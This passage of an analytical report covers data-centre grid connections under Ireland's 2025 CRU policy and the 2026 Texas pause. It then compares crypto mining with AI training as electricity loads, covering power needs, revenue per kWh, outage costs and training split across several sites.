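The CRU replaced the 2021 rules on 12 December 2025, but applications made before that date stay under them. The new policy gives developers a way to connect if they add enough generation or storage to match their demand. In announcing it, the CRU described data centres as core infrastructure for an innovative economy.

The requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The CRU measures this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts here.

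| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None, but grid operators still consider the location |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | A generator on the site's side of the meter that covers its full import capacity |
| 10 MVA or more | A power plant or storage, on site or nearby, that covers its full import capacity and sells into the wholesale market |

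For the largest sites, "nearby" refers to the plant's position on the grid rather than its distance, and the plant should ideally connect at the same point on the network as the data centre. According to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), another law firm's summary, developers can build the plant themselves or pay another company to provide it, and several data centres may be able to share one.

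Each plant counts for less than its full capacity because generators break down and batteries run out. If gas plants counted for 90% of their capacity and batteries for 40%, a 100 MW data centre would need either 111 MW of gas generation or 250 MW of batteries. These percentages are illustrative. The actual ones depend on the technology and come from Ireland's capacity auctions.

A large data centre still draws power from the grid and pays network charges, but its power plant can supply about as much as the site adds to demand. The data centre cannot start up or expand until the plant is ready. If the plant later proves unreliable, grid operators can reduce how much power the site may draw.

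A data centre that meets the generation requirement is exempt from a separate obligation to cut demand in a supply emergency, which gives it more protection than Kazakhstan's miners had. But the plant used to meet the requirement is less attractive to investors than other new generation, because it can bid only for one-year capacity contracts, while other new plants can usually get ten-year ones.

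Sites of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of their annual demand with electricity from new renewable plants in Ireland. They have six years from first receiving power to reach that level. Because the match is annual, a data centre can count wind power from one month against electricity it used on a still evening in another. Generation that meets the renewable requirement can also count towards the required on-site or nearby capacity, but only at its reduced value.

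The wind industry welcomed the policy. The head of Wind Energy Ireland told RTÉ that the policy would support new wind farms. Friends of the Earth's *CRU decision risks putting Ireland back in climate laggard territory* (2025) objected that the regulator had not accepted a duty under climate law to require emissions cuts.

Grid limits seem to have driven both Irish decisions. The new policy sets conditions on generation, location and renewable power, not on water or noise. Concern about emissions may have influenced the renewable requirement, which was missing from the February 2025 draft. The government still wants more data centres, and in January 2026 it published a plan to place very large electricity users near renewable generation, especially from 2030.

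Demand could grow substantially under these rules. Early responses to a survey by Ireland's grid operators suggest that data centres could add 5.8 gigawatts (GW) in the medium term. That is more than six times their average load in 2025, although developers may not build all of it.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop approving data-centre connections until they had audited the projects. The order covered the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

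The order covered data centres of every size and type, including crypto mines, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A miner and an AI developer waiting for a connection therefore faced the same delay, unlike in Russia. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the order did not affect data centres already operating. It also did not apply to sites that generated all their own power without connecting to ERCOT, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid.

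The audit asked developers about their electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership and plans to limit noise. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey on water and power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. This time, projects that did not cooperate could not connect to the grid, and 95% had responded by 3 December. The answers remain mostly confidential. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish theirs.

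On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air-pollution permits, to stop approving permits for data-centre projects. The commission resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

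By then, ERCOT had only finished collecting information about effects on communities, though some news reports said the audit was complete. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings to the Public Utility Commission on 17 December. Grid connections therefore still appeared to be on hold at the beginning of December, even though environmental permits were moving again.

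Approvals may not return to normal for long after the audit ends. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She said data-centre development should stop until the state had laws to protect residents, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reported that she doubts she can stop projects already approved. A bill that a majority of the state senate supports would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027.

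### Was the Texas grid the reason?

Abbott wrote that the growth in requests could endanger the grid's reliability. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reported that demand reached a record 91 GW on 22 July. The requests totalled more than five times that record.

But many of those projects will never be built. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the load would not come to Texas. Developers can request power at several sites for a project they intend to build only once. To expose such requests, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and prove that they control a site. They must also pay most of the cost of grid upgrades and accept disconnection in an emergency.

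Even so, if only a tenth of the requested load arrived, it would add 47 GW, more than half of the record peak. ERCOT had already planned to address this with a study called Batch Zero, which would work out how much power the grid could give each project in the first group, but Abbott's order postponed it. ERCOT had also planned to audit several proposals before Abbott intervened, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026).

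Public opposition better explains why Abbott stopped approvals in August. He was seeking re-election amid a backlash against data centres, Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026) reported, and protesters had rallied at the state capitol in July. In May, Hill County had approved a one-year moratorium over fears about water and quality of life, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Earlier in the summer, Abbott had told regulators to make data centres both pay for their own electrical infrastructure and lower residents' bills.

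The audit's questions about noise, lighting, traffic and tax breaks also go well beyond what a grid operator needs to know. Tax breaks for data centres cost Texas more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. The benefits to towns are disputed. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the Stargate AI campus in Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%.

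The grid gave Abbott a reason to act and a way to do it, since he could stop projects by withholding connections. Unlike the governments of Kazakhstan and Kosovo, he was not forced to act by a blackout. The pause did not satisfy many opponents. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called it "all hat and no cattle", and Hinojosa said it was too little, too late.

### Own gas plants as a way out

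Limits on connections delay new sites but rarely shut existing ones. British Columbia's fixed allocation for new AI projects works similarly. Kern cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the last two of Stargate's eight buildings in Abilene probably began operating around 1 November, during the Texas pause.

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can build their own generation, usually fuelled by gas because it can run day and night. Kern describes a plant that Chevron is developing to supply Microsoft without using the Texas grid. The main attraction is speed, because a company that has already bought expensive processors loses income while they sit idle. The National Law Review warned lenders to prepare for open-ended approval delays.

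The plant is a significant expense, but it usually costs much less than the data centre. If a gas plant costs $2 million per megawatt, one for a 300 MW site would cost $600 million. The data centre would cost $2.4 billion to $4.5 billion, based on CoinShares' estimate of $8 million to $15 million per megawatt for an AI site. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators. If six 50 MW turbines could carry the load, the owner would need a seventh to cover repairs, and perhaps an eighth in case another failed at the same time.

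Developers who generate their own power from gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection may also have to wait for turbines. A few manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 many buyers had to wait several years for delivery. Smaller turbines and engines may arrive sooner, but they usually burn more gas for each kWh.

Fuel costs depend heavily on location. A plant that turns half the energy in its gas into electricity spends about 2 cents per kWh on fuel when gas costs $3 per million British thermal units, and nearly 7 cents when it costs $10. Texas prices have usually been closer to $3 and European prices closer to $10. The site also needs a reliable gas supply, and 1,000 MW of generation would burn roughly 4.5 million cubic metres a day. Where gas runs short, as in Iran in winter, a private plant would compete for it with homes and public power stations.

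Gas plants also face public opposition. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Democrats and Republicans fought projects partly because they feared pollution from new gas generators. Abbott's September order threatened the option of running data centres on off-grid gas plants, because even a plant that never connects to the grid needs an air permit. Campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker said the environmental regulator had still sent preliminary approvals for three gas projects within days of the order. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved.

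Data centres have less room to avoid the grid in Ireland than in Texas. Irish government policy opposes data centres that run mainly on fossil fuel generated on site without an electricity connection. The CRU's rules make the largest sites connect their power plants to the public grid, so the plants can supply other customers during a shortage. Kazakhstan's proposed 70/30 arrangement has a similar aim. An off-grid site in Texas uses none of the grid's capacity, but its generators cannot help when the grid runs short.

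## Mining and AI training compared as electricity users

A 40 MW crypto mine and a 40 MW AI training site put about the same load on a grid. Their owners differ in how much they earn from each kilowatt-hour, what an outage costs them and how easily they can leave.

### How much power a training run needs

A mine can be any size, because each machine earns money on its own. A training run has to finish in a reasonable time, so its developer uses the amount of computation to work out how many chips are needed. Developers count computation in operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

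Suppose an AI training run needs 10²⁶ operations and must finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It must perform about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the total is about 40 MW.

These are cautious assumptions for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The chip draws about 0.7 kW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for other computing equipment where it has no better data, and by at least 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives at least 1.46 kW per chip. The H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that many developers use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a run achieves only part of its peak speed, and the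 example assumes 20%. At 30%, the figure in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the same run would need 27 MW.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws 196 kW, including cooling. At 30% of peak speed, 107 of these racks could complete the run in 100 days while drawing 21 MW.

The largest runs are much bigger. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025. Finishing that in 100 days would take about 200 MW with the older chips or 105 MW with the newer ones. Developers have probably used much more power for runs since then, because the power needed to train a leading model has more than doubled every year. Epoch AI expects the largest single runs to draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW in 2030.

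Individual AI data centers have already passed 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. Adding 20% for cooling and losses brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin could have 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028. A site's owner may divide it among many users, so these figures don't measure the power used by single training runs.

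### The same loads on four grids

The table compares three loads with demand in Kazakhstan, Iran, Kosovo and Abkhazia. Kosovo's demand peaked at 1,468 MW one December, according to Scan TV's *Energy consumption increases in Kosovo*. KESCO's *Electricity consumption reaches record levels, over 500 Megawatts imported per hour* reports a peak close to 1,500 MW, either later or in another cold spell. Iran's figure is a rough estimate that adds its largest recent summer shortfall to the 60,000 MW it could produce in 2021. Abkhazia's figure is its average supply in 2025. Its winter peak must be higher, so the three loads would be smaller percentages of peak demand than that row shows.

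| Place | Demand (MW) | 40 MW | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | about 75,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Kazakhstan | 17,724 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Kosovo | about 1,500 | 2.7% | 13% | 67% |
| Abkhazia | 283 (average) | 14% | 71% | 353% |

A grid may have no power to spare even for a relatively small load. A 200 MW load would be a tiny share of Iran's electricity use in a normal year, but the country has been more than 14,000 MW short on summer days, and any new load makes that shortage worse.

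A shortfall of about 200 MW can force power cuts on a small grid like Kosovo's. In January 2026 the country's main supplier scheduled about a quarter less electricity than its customers used, leaving an average gap of roughly 211 MWh each hour. The grid operator cut customers off as a last resort, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo’s electricity crisis exposes years of neglect and policy missteps*. A data centre that scheduled its purchases properly would not cause the same emergency. The operator told Argus (2024) that its network could carry up to 1,850 MW, about 400 MW more than the peak it expected that winter. The network might therefore have room for a 200 MW site, but running the site all year would use 1.75 billion kWh, slightly more than the country's entire electricity shortage in 2025.

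### What AI earns from a kilowatt-hour

Many developers rent chips by the hour, so dividing the hourly price by the chip's power draw gives its revenue per kWh. An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and draws 1.4 kW brings in $1.68 per kWh. An average mining machine earned 5.4 cents per kWh at the hashprice of 30 November 2026.

The first two H100 prices in the table are for one-year contracts and come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Nebius, a cloud company, has charged the on-demand price since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The GB200 price is SemiAnalysis' retail figure.

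| Use of the power | Price per chip-hour | Power per chip (kW) | Revenue per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 1.4 | $1.21 |
| H100, contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 1.4 | $1.68 |
| H100, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | 1.4 | $3.21 |
| GB200, retail | $4.00 | 2.7 | $1.48 |
| Average mining machine, November 2026 | – | – | $0.054 |

AI therefore earns roughly 20 to 60 times as much from each kWh as mining. SemiAnalysis puts the GB200's power use at only 1.87 kW, which would raise its revenue to $2.14 per kWh, but the 1.87 kW probably leaves out the building's cooling.

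The comparison comes at a bad time for miners. CoinLab notes that hashprice in late November was below the record low set in February. Late in the 2021 boom, with bitcoin at about $65,000 and the network at about 160 exahashes per second, hashprice was around $365. At that hashprice, a machine of today's average efficiency would have earned about 76 cents per kWh, still well below the lowest H100 figure in the table. Chip rents, meanwhile, have risen. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that the H100's rental price went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another price index, which is up 35% this year for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200.

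A developer training a model on its own chips earns no rent from them during the run, but the rental price is still a fair measure of what the computing is worth, since the developer could have rented the chips out instead.

AI chips are also expensive, which reduces the profit from renting them out. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a very large buyer $1.17 an hour to own. At a rent of $2.35, that leaves $1.18 an hour, or 84 cents per kWh. A smaller company would pay more for its chips and keep less, but it could still afford electricity at prices that would force any mine to close. At Kosovo's average import price of about 16 euro cents per kWh, electricity would cost roughly a tenth of the H100's rental income and more than three times what a miner earns.

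### Why AI has less need of cheap power

The 40 MW run uses 96 million kWh in 100 days. At 10 cents per kWh the power costs $9.6 million, and at 3 cents it costs $2.9 million. Renting 29,000 chips for the same period at $2.35 an hour each costs about $164 million. Moving the run to a country with 3-cent power would save $6.7 million, or 4% of the rent, but a five-day delay in starting would cost more than that in rent on idle chips.

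AI developers can also afford their own power plants more easily than miners can. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of an AI site, including chips, at about $30 million per megawatt of total power. A gas plant at $2 million per megawatt would add about 7%. A miner can build and equip a site for about $2 million per megawatt, based on figures from the mining company IREN in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so the same plant would double the cost of a mine.

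An AI developer might choose a power-short country to get a grid connection sooner. In the United States, requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Kemelova reports an estimate by the UN's economic commission for Europe that building and connecting a large data centre takes two to five years and that expanding a grid can take more than ten. A government that could offer 200 MW next year could attract developers even at 10 cents per kWh, but few governments that are rationing electricity can make that offer.

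Mining companies seem to see AI as a more valuable use of their grid connections. Listed miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Frances. CoinShares expects them to get up to 70% of their revenue from this work by the end of 2026, compared with about 30% earlier in the year.

### Saved checkpoints and idle hours

A training run can resume after an outage because the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current parameters and the other data needed to continue. The developer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. With hourly checkpoints, an unexpected power cut erases half an hour of work on average. If the grid operator announces the cut in advance, the developer can save just before it and lose almost nothing.

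Checkpoints preserve training progress, but the chips still earn nothing while the power is off. The table gives the cost of one idle hour per megawatt, assuming electricity at 5 cents per kWh, an average mining machine at November's hashprice and an H100 at $2.35 an hour.

| | Crypto mine | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Income or computing lost | $54 | $1,680 |
| Electricity not bought | $50 | $50 |
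| Net cost of the idle hour | $4 | $1,630 |

At these prices, a one-week cutoff like the one Kazakhstan first announced in January 2022 would cost the owner of a 40 MW mine about $27,000 and an AI developer about $11 million.

Rolling blackouts are worse for AI training than a few isolated cuts. Under Abkhazia's schedule of December 2024, homes had power for 14 hours and 40 minutes a day, with three interruptions. If a training run took half an hour to restart after each interruption, it would compute for about 13 hours a day, and a 100-day run would last about 182 days. A miner on the same schedule would lose two-fifths of its income but also save two-fifths of its power bill. The AI developer would pay for its chips throughout, and might finish the model after competitors had released better ones.

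Still, training can tolerate interruptions better than a service answering customers can, so Frances's claim that AI workloads cannot tolerate them is too strong. Norris and colleagues, whose 2025 study Epoch AI cites, found that US grids could supply 76,000 MW of new load if data centres cut back for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. At $1,630 per megawatt for each hour, that would cost about $36,000 per megawatt, or 0.25% of the year's rental value. Kazakhstan's 2021 shortage mainly affected the evening. Switching off for three hours every night over five winter months would idle an AI site for about 5% of the year.

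A developer can also run diesel generators during blackouts. Data centres usually have them, though Epoch AI notes that the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to carry their full load. Supplying 40 MW for more than nine hours a day would burn about 100,000 litres of diesel. At $1 a litre, that costs $100,000 a day, compared with $600,000 for leaving the chips idle. Tankers would have to deliver the fuel every day, often in a country that is also short of fuel. Developers would rather avoid all this, and most can afford to build elsewhere.

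### Arriving and leaving

Miners can move machines between countries within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, which is considered extraordinarily fast. A grid operator would therefore have far more warning of an AI site than KEGOC had of the miners in 2021.

AI data centres are also harder to relocate than mines. For each megawatt of AI computing equipment, about $26 million goes on servers and networks, which an owner could in principle ship elsewhere, and another $12 million goes on the building, land and utility works. A developer abandoning a 40 MW site would leave about $400 million behind, while a miner with IREN's costs would leave $30 million. The AI chips would also sit idle until another site with suitable cooling was ready. Once a site is running, its owner therefore has strong reasons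 to accept a higher tariff or pay for a new power plant instead of moving.

### Can officials find it?

Unlicensed miners in Iran and Abkhazia kept operating by spreading machines across homes, farms and workshops. A conventional AI training site is much easier to see. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images by looking for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. It can often estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans.

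The method works best for large sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%, and says sites below 100 MW are harder to find. An outside observer could miss a 40 MW site, especially in an old factory, but the local grid operator could not, because a load that size needs its own substation or a heavy line. Working out who is using the chips is harder, since cloud companies often keep their customers' identities secret.

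### What the host country gets

AI sites do not clearly create more permanent jobs than mines. Officials expect 250 to 500 jobs at Kazakhstan's planned 1,000 MW of data centres, or at most one for every two megawatts. The mining firm BTC.kz had 70 employees when it ran a 35 MW mine near Ekibastuz, about two per megawatt, though some of them may have worked elsewhere.

A host country can collect far more from AI than from mining. A charge of 3 cents per kWh would take more than half of an average miner's revenue but less than 2% of an H100's rental income at the March price. The charge would raise about $10.5 million a year from a 40 MW site. Kazakhstan has instead offered its AI data centres cheap electricity.

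Other customers may also gain if the grid has spare capacity. Dinara Berdigulova, the researcher who proposed connection rules for Kazakhstan, told Qazinform about a US study by EPRI, which estimated that doubling data-centre capacity had cut household electricity rates by about 4% because more users shared the grid's fixed costs. She added that prices can rise where new supply fails to keep up with demand, as is usual in the countries that expelled miners.

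### Splitting a run across several grids

A developer that cannot get 1,000 MW from one grid might get 200 MW from each of five. In the usual method of training across sites, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated, update their copies and begin the next batch. Google used this method across several buildings for Gemini 2.5, and Nvidia tested it on a large model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

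Epoch AI examined how a 10,000 MW AI training run could be spread across the eastern United States. Its plan places data centres beside 23 existing gas plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and links the sites with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would take about 5 seconds to process each batch and under a quarter of a second to exchange results. Even if they did no computing during the exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

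That design needs far more fibre capacity than ordinary internet connections provide. Sites on slower connections can exchange results less often, but this makes the training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that training this way across eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing for the same result. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six, though nobody has tested the method at that scale.

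The table applies these factors to a 200 MW run, assuming the developer adds chips to finish on time. The fibre row leaves out the delay of up to 5%.

| Arrangement | Total power (MW) | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 200 | 200 MW |
| 8 sites with dedicated fibre | 200 | 25 MW |
| 8 sites exchanging results rarely | 300 | 37.5 MW |
| 10,000 sites exchanging results rarely | 1,200 | 120 kW |

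A training run that would take 13% of Kosovo's peak demand at a single site would take less than 2% if it were split across eight fibre-linked sites, with one in Kosovo. Each government would receive only a modest request for power, so a limit that would stop the full run at one site might not stop any of the eight. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes American developers turning to split runs because enough power for a single giant site is hard to find.

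Splitting training across sites can also reduce the harm from peak-hour rationing. Iran is shortest of power on summer afternoons and Kosovo on winter evenings, so a developer could cut back at one site while others carried on. This works only if the software can continue without the missing site. If it has to wait, splitting makes training less reliable. Eight sites that each have power 95% of the time, and whose outages are unrelated, would all have power at the same time only 66% of the time.

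Hiding a training run across thousands of small sites, as Iran's miners hide their machines, would be far more expensive. The 120 kW sites in the table are not much bigger than the illegal farms found in Tehran province, but each would hold about $2.6 million of computing equipment. Together they would use six times the power of one large site. In December 2025, the largest active network of this kind that Epoch AI found was about as fast as 2,250 of the chips in the 40 MW example, which would draw only 3 MW. Such projects have been growing by about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times for the largest conventional runs, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

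Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, may be easier to spread across sites. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which separate sites can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. If developers did more of their training this way, they could make better use of small blocks of power.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites of up to about 1,000 MW, because a training run split across several sites needs more permits, has more links that can fail and is harder to engineer.

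### Chips, fibre, staff and export controls

A country with enough electricity may still be unable to host AI training. Chips are the most obvious obstacle. SemiAnalysis found in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. AI companies were signing four- and five-year contracts for 50 MW or 100 MW at a time, and 50 MW can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A new operator in a country with unreliable power would have to compete with these buyers. The International Energy Agency, which Kemelova cites, also warns of limited supplies of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

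Advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers, and the United States restricts their export. Miners faced no comparable barrier, even in Iran. A 40 MW load would be tiny beside Iran's peak demand, but an AI project there might never apply for a grid connection because it couldn't get the chips. Kazakhstan's data centres at Ekibastuz also depend on US permission to import them.

Export controls can also tighten a grid limit. A host that can obtain only chips that are half as efficient would need 80 MW for a training run that otherwise takes 40 MW. In Abkhazia, 80 MW would be more than a quarter of average supply and roughly twice what the remaining miners use.

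Fibre matters much more for a training run split between sites than for a run at a single site. A text dataset of 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, takes up around 400 terabytes. A 10-gigabit business connection could deliver it in under four days, after which the run could continue offline. Abkhazia's night-time internet shutdowns would therefore not stop a run at one site, although its foreign operators would lose contact with it. The link between sites in Epoch AI's 10,000 MW design would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Smaller models need much less capacity, but a developer would still have to secure dedicated fibre across several borders.

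Staff are probably easier to bring in than chips. A training site needs people who can maintain liquid cooling, high-speed networks and thousands of servers, and Epoch AI lists the shortage of such workers as an obstacle to building in many places. A well-funded developer could fly in a few hundred specialists, though sanctions or a risk of conflict would make that harder in Iran and Abkhazia than in Kazakhstan or Kosovo.
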